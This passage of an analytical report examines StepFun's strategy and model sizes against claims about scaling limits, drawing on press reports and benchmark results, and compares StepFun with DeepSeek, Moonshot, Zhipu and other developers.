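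StepFun hoped that its own users would supply some of the data. Along with its first models, it announced two consumer apps: Yuewen (跃问), an assistant similar to ChatGPT, and Maopaoya (冒泡鸭), in which users chat with role-playing characters. Early members of the product team told 虎嗅网 that they believed in a "data flywheel", in which a good model would attract users to the apps, their conversations and feedback would improve the model, and the improved model would attract more users. Almost every Chinese company developing large models made a similar argument in early 2024. Jiang said in an interview that March that StepFun would concentrate on consumers instead of building customised models for businesses, and that it was spending several million yuan a month on advertising for each product.

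StepFun's apps did not attract enough users. In December 2024, ByteDance's assistant Doubao had 75 million monthly users in China and Moonshot's Kimi had 21 million, according to the research firm QuestMobile. Yuewen was not in the top ten. The leading app for chatting with characters had 6.6 million, and Maopaoya was not near the top of that category. That month, StepFun stopped most of the advertising for Maopaoya and merged its team into Yuewen's. It closed Maopaoya in September 2025.

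More users would have helped the model less than the flywheel idea implies. The team found that entertainment chats on Maopaoya did little for the model's general abilities, and that more chatting did not speed up its progress on complex tasks.

An app's conversations would also have supplied too little text to replace the pretraining data. With a million users a day, each typing a thousand tokens (a generous assumption), an app would collect under 0.4 trillion tokens in a year, less than 4% of the 10 trillion in the cost example. To be valuable, the conversations would have had to show which answers people found useful, but a user's enjoyment of talking to a fictional character reveals little about whether a proof or a program is correct.

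TMTPost's *StepAI Announces Key AI Model Developments, Predicts Shift in C-End Traffic Investment*, an interview from after DeepSeek's sudden success, reports Jiang as saying that paying for users no longer made sense for AI products. DeepSeek had gained tens of millions of users with almost no marketing. But Jiang still held that applications provide valuable data for improving models. Maopaoya is poor evidence for this, though it could be true of other applications, such as coding tools, where the user's next step often shows whether the answer worked.

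### People and money

In July 2024, Jiang also described people as a limit. Six Chinese start-ups were competing for the same engineers, and most could offer little beyond a vision and a valuation. StepFun also had its supply of chips and the reputations of Jiang and Zhang Xiangyu. 虎嗅网 describes recruits who accepted lower salaries than before and took the difference in share options that vested over two to four years. Duan Nan, who had led StepFun's work on video generation, left in June 2025 with several core members of the team. StepFun has notified at least 30 former employees that it is buying back their options. The former employees and the company could not agree on a price, and the dispute was still in court in November 2026.

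Jiang's third warning was about investors' doubts over the return on their money. Alex Zhou of Qiming Venture Partners, an early investor in StepFun, gave this warning some support at the same Shanghai conference. He put global AI investment in 2023 at $22.4 billion, most of it in companies developing large models, and expected more investment to go to applications in the near future.

StepFun nevertheless kept raising money. In December 2024 it completed a round of several hundred million dollars, according to the text of zhangxinyue's report, although the headline gives $100 million. A state-owned Shanghai investment company and Tencent were among the main investors. ifeng Tech's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026) reports a round of over 5 billion yuan (about $700 million) in January 2026 and another of nearly $2.5 billion in May, when the investors included the phone maker ZTE and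 several electronics manufacturers. StepFun was also preparing to list in Hong Kong at a valuation of up to $12 billion.

StepFun's revenue for 2025 was nearly 500 million yuan, or about $70 million, and it raised more than forty times that amount in those two rounds. Ignoring other expenses, that revenue would cover the chip rental for the mixture-of-experts model in the cost example about eight times, but it would not cover the dense model's once. StepFun's rival 01.AI did not think the expense worthwhile, and in 2025 it stopped training models of more than a trillion parameters and began helping businesses use DeepSeek's models instead.

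## Claims that scaling had reached its limits, and what followed

01.AI retreated from trillion-parameter models after several months of developments that cast doubt on scaling. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which performed better when it reasoned for longer. Late that year, staff at American companies were reportedly disappointed with their next models, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model built on a base model that had been cheap to train. Jiang responded at length only to o1.

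### Disappointing training runs

Employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told several publications in late 2024 that their companies' next models were falling short of expectations. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that all three were shifting their attention from pretraining to fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and to having models reason in several steps before answering.

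These reports are better evidence about people's expectations than about the scaling law. Under the original DeepMind formula, ten times as much compute, split optimally between parameters and data, reduces the loss above the floor by about 30%. A model that achieved this could still disappoint people who had hoped for another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Showing that the law had failed would require comparing the new models' losses with the predicted ones, and outsiders did not have those figures.

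Jiang does not appear to have replied to the reports in public. In July 2024, months before they came out, he had warned that data, people and doubts about returns might slow scaling. His rival Yang Zhilin did respond to the reports, saying in KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder* that the law still worked but that developers had begun to scale different things.

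Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar argument that December (quoted in Willison, 2024). He conceded that larger models were improving less on hard tests than their predecessors had, but argued that scaling was continuing because developers could now also use compute after training, as OpenAI did with its o3 model. Both men had a commercial interest in saying that scaling continued, so Clark's concession is more informative than the rest of his argument.

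Opinion has since reversed. 界面新闻 reports that after OpenAI and Anthropic released strong new flagship models in 2026, the industry generally believes that larger pretraining still brings gains. The sizes of those models are secret, and their makers also changed the data and the later training, so the models are weaker evidence than a published loss curve would be. Still, they make it unlikely that pretraining had reached its limits in late 2024.

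### Reasoning models

OpenAI showed with o1 that a model's answers improve when it spends more compute producing them. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared this to the scaling law for training. This method let developers improve a model without making it larger, which gave them a reason to doubt that they needed a trillion parameters.

Jiang replied at the Apsara Conference a week later, where he left open whether parameters had to keep growing. According to Geopolitechs' transcript, he also said that little about the GPT approach had been new since 2018 apart from the mixture of experts.

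Jiang still considered the ability of the base model (the model after pretraining) a key factor in how well a model learns from its own attempts. Training has nothing to reward if the model never produces a correct solution. If larger models produce correct solutions more often, they have more to learn from.

Jiang also expected the new approach to be expensive, leaving fewer companies able to compete. He said, without giving a source, that OpenAI had used tens of thousands of H100 chips for several months. Zhu Jun, chief scientist of the video-generation company Shengshu AI, said on the same panel that reinforcement learning has less to guide it in driving and creative writing. A program can check a proof or a piece of code, but a good result in those fields is much harder to define.

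By May 2025, Jiang was treating pretraining and reinforcement learning as parts of one programme. TMTPost reports that he listed combining the two first among StepFun's three technical directions.

Jiang suggested that reinforcement learning might amplify the benefit of model size, but this remained hard to test for some time. *Ring-Zero* (2026) explains that limited compute had largely confined research on reinforcement learning without human-annotated data to small models. It applied this type of training to a trillion-parameter model. Simply scaling up the method often produced reasoning that was hard to read and needlessly long, so the researchers had to change the training process. This is a useful step, but settling Jiang's question requires giving a smaller and a larger model the same reinforcement learning and comparing how much each improves.

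Developers of these models still disagree. One unnamed developer told 界面新闻 in December 2026 that reinforcement learning mostly adds decorative detail, and that a better base model gives it a higher starting point. The second claim is plausible, but the first is hard to reconcile with GLM-5.3, which improved a great deal after an extra month of reinforcement learning on an unchanged base model.

### DeepSeek and efficiency

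DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a few weeks after reporting the low training cost of DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was built. Many people concluded that clever engineering mattered more than size. 01.AI acted on that view more fully than its competitors. According to 虎嗅网, its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said he wanted the company to be the first of China's six leading AI start-ups to embrace DeepSeek's models completely.

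StepFun did not adopt DeepSeek's models. In May 2025, Jiang told TMTPost that the company would keep developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers use to build others, because AGI depended on them. The main lesson he drew from DeepSeek was about advertising. He does not appear to have said whether DeepSeek's success changed his mind about a trillion parameters.

Jiang could reasonably have answered that DeepSeek built R1 on a large model. That model, V3, has 671 billion total parameters, more than any main language model StepFun has announced since Step-2. V3 was cheap to train largely because only a small fraction of its parameters are active for each token, so it is better evidence for mixtures of experts than for small models.

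Efficiency and scale are also less opposed than the argument implies. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the American company Thinking Machines Lab, reviewed the history of scaling laws in a June 2026 post, which 机器之心 (2026) translated into Chinese. She describes 2017 experiments by Hestness and colleagues on translation, image classification, language modelling and speech recognition. Better model designs lowered the curve relating error to data but left its slope about the same. If this holds for today's models, an efficient design gives a lower loss at every size, and making the model larger still reduces the loss.

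DeepSeek's choices support this reading. In April 2026 it released V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion total parameters. By September it was reportedly training a model with about 2 trillion parameters and planning one with 8 trillion. Huxiu attributes the change to money. DeepSeek had relied on its founder Liang Wenfeng's investment firm until June 2026, when it raised about $7.4 billion, and by September it was completing a second round of similar size. The new funding may explain the 8-trillion-parameter plan, but V4-Pro came out two months before the first round closed.

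V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many total parameters as V3 but only 1.3 times as many active ones, so most of the added parameters are not used for any given token.

### StepFun's smaller models

StepFun itself went the other way after Step-2.

| Model | Launch | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-2 | July 2024 | about 1 trillion | not disclosed | not known |
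| Step 3 | July 2025 | 321 billion | 38 billion | 12% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | February 2026 | 196 billion | 11 billion | 6% |
| Step 5 | December 2026 | about 600 billion | 27 billion | 4.5% |

StepFun's stated aim for Step 3 was to make text cheaper to generate. A model generates text one token at a time, and chips spend much of that time waiting for parameters and stored information about the earlier text to arrive from memory. StepFun's technical paper, *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), describes two remedies: a design that stores less information about the earlier text, and a system that runs different parts of the model on separate groups of chips. In StepFun's test, Step 3 generated up to 4,039 tokens per second per chip, compared with 2,324 for DeepSeek-V3 in the same set-up. Step 3 had slightly more active parameters than V3, so the number of active parameters alone does not determine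 the cost of running a model.

StepFun prioritized speed in agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser, when it designed Step 3.5 Flash. According to StepFun's paper *Step 3.5 Flash*, agents make delay a third design constraint, alongside intelligence and cost. If an agent has to generate 100,000 tokens to finish a job, this takes about ten minutes at 170 tokens per second, roughly the speed of Step 3.5 Flash in its first week on the model marketplace OpenRouter. At 50 tokens per second, it takes over half an hour.

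Most of the speed comes from the design. The model drafts several tokens ahead and checks them together, and in three of every four layers it looks back over only the last 512 tokens instead of the whole text. In trials on a smaller model, looking back over the whole text in every layer took nearly three times as much of this computation. Limiting the range lowered the average test score from 33.2 to 32.5, but the engineers recovered about half of the loss by enlarging part of the short-range layers.

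They also kept the model under 200 billion parameters so that it would run on a workstation with 128 gigabytes of memory. In a common compressed format that uses half a byte per parameter, 196 billion parameters occupy 98 gigabytes, while a trillion would occupy 500. Using fewer experts per token would not reduce the memory needed to hold the parameters.

StepFun's base model scored 31.6% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, ahead of a DeepSeek base model more than three times its size. If total parameters determine how much a model can know, as Tang Jie argued, the larger model should have had its clearest advantage on recall. However, StepFun reported the result itself, and the two companies used different training data.

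The argument from phones is weaker. 界面新闻 suggests that a medium-sized model in StepFun's data centres is easier to pair with the small models on its customers' devices, but this is the reporter's explanation, not StepFun's. It fits StepFun's business, since the company's models were on more than 42 million phones by early 2026 and it launched its own phone in October for 3,999 yuan. But a phone that contacts a data centre does not have to store the larger model. The user would notice slow or expensive answers, and speed and price depend more on active parameters and answer length than on total size.

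StepFun worked to shorten Step 5's output, and the final version used 53% fewer output tokens and cost 36% less per task than the September preview. Both versions have a "narrow and deep" design, which passes each token through more but smaller layers than usual. DoNews' *阶跃杀回第一梯队，Agent开始算总账* (2026) gives the number of layers as 92. In remarks reported by 每日经济新闻 (2026) in December, Zhang Xiangyu, now StepFun's chief scientist, explained that a deeper network might do more of its reasoning internally and therefore write less.

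Zhang credited much of the saving to good post-training data and said there was no clear evidence that depth had caused it. The preview had the same basic design, so depth can hardly explain the improvement between the two versions. Zhang also said that adding layers had not really solved reasoning over many steps, which is a reason to be cautious about Tang's view that a model's effective depth determines how long a chain of reasoning it can sustain.

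It is unclear whether StepFun gave up on Jiang's claim or lacked the resources to act on it, but a chip shortage alone does not explain its smaller models. StepFun trained Step 3.5 Flash on a cluster of 4,096 H800s. At the speed DeepSeek got from the same type of chip, that cluster could train the trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in the earlier cost example in about seven weeks.

Overall funding probably did matter, because the company would also have had to pay for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving the model to users while developing a phone. Its two funding rounds in 2026 brought in about $3.2 billion, roughly a fifth of what DeepSeek's two rounds would raise.

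The difference in products explains Step 3.5 Flash well but Step 5 less well. Step 5 is too large for a 128-gigabyte workstation, and StepFun sells it for programming and professional work, where it competes with models several times its size. Jiang does not appear to have withdrawn his statement that AGI requires a trillion parameters, and none of these models is a counterexample, since none is AGI. But he had also concluded that a company pursuing AGI should already be training models of that size, and StepFun has not announced a new one since Step-2.

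### Rivals above a trillion parameters

Several of StepFun's competitors have passed a trillion, and some plan to go much further. The figures differ a good deal in reliability.

| Model or plan | Total parameters | Active parameters | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | disclosed by DeepSeek |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | disclosed by Moonshot |
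| Qwen3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 2.4 trillion | not given | stated as fact by 界面新闻 |
| Alibaba's next generation | 5 to 10 trillion | not given | public statement by its chief executive |
| DeepSeek's planned model | 8 trillion | not given | press report of remarks to investors |
| ByteDance's model in training | up to 10 trillion | not given | press report citing unnamed sources |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | about 8 trillion | not given | industry estimate |
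| Astra (OpenAI) | about 10 trillion | not given | rumour |

Kimi K3 is the clearest case of scaling in both senses. It sends each token through 16 of its 896 experts, but those experts and the shared parts of the model still total nearly four times Step 5's active parameters. Nobody has reported active parameter counts for the larger planned models, so it is impossible to tell how much more computation they involve.

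Two of the remaining Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, are still below a trillion parameters. 界面新闻 reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.4 has 750 billion and MiniMax's M3 has 428 billion, and it cites market rumors that both companies are preparing successors of about 3 trillion. If the rumor about Zhipu is right, Tang's company will be adding parameters soon after he argued that developers should count compute instead.

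Huxiu attributes the renewed interest in size partly to agents. One weak step can ruin the result of a long task, so a model needs to be competent at everything it may have to do, and more parameters give it room for broader knowledge. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without an error only 37% of the time, while one that is right 99.9% of the time does so 90% of the time. StepFun argued instead that agents call for a small, fast model. Both arguments are reasonable, and which is stronger depends on whether agents fail more often because they lack ability or because they are too slow and expensive to use.

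Weng's post gives reason for caution about the plans for 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Developers usually fit a scaling law to small training runs and extrapolate to the large one, and she warns that limited data and details of the fitting make this difficult. She adds that researchers need to study separately whether a lower pretraining loss leads to better results after post-training. A 10-trillion-parameter model could therefore reach its predicted loss and still perform worse as a product than the company had hoped.

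### Step 5 on the Artificial Analysis index

StepFun's best evidence that it did not need a trillion parameters is Step 5's score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests of skills such as programming, scientific reasoning and office work. The model scored 40 at its launch, the highest of any tested model known to have fewer than a trillion parameters, according to ifanr's *国产大模型再迎新进展！阶跃 Step 5 发布，智能与效率同步提升* (2026). That comparison excludes models of undisclosed size, including those from the leading American companies.

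Reports of the launch give no overall rank. The September preview had scored 44, and Artificial Analysis' *Step 5 Preview* ranks it 25th of 200 models in its price class, where the median score was 25, so at least 24 models were ahead of it. The preview and the final version may not have been scored on the same edition of the index, so the lower score need not mean a worse model. GLM-5.3's much higher score that summer presumably came from a different edition too.

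The preview also ranked above Kimi K3, which has more than four times as many parameters. ifanr's *24 小时内，阶跃新旗舰 Step 5 Preview 晋升至 AA 全球开源前二！* (2026) reports that this put it second among open models worldwide on 20 September, although Artificial Analysis' page lists the preview as proprietary. DoNews adds that it cost clearly less per task than K3. This is a success for a smaller model, but StepFun's preview was two months newer and had different training data and post-training, so the result cannot show what StepFun would have gained from a larger model.
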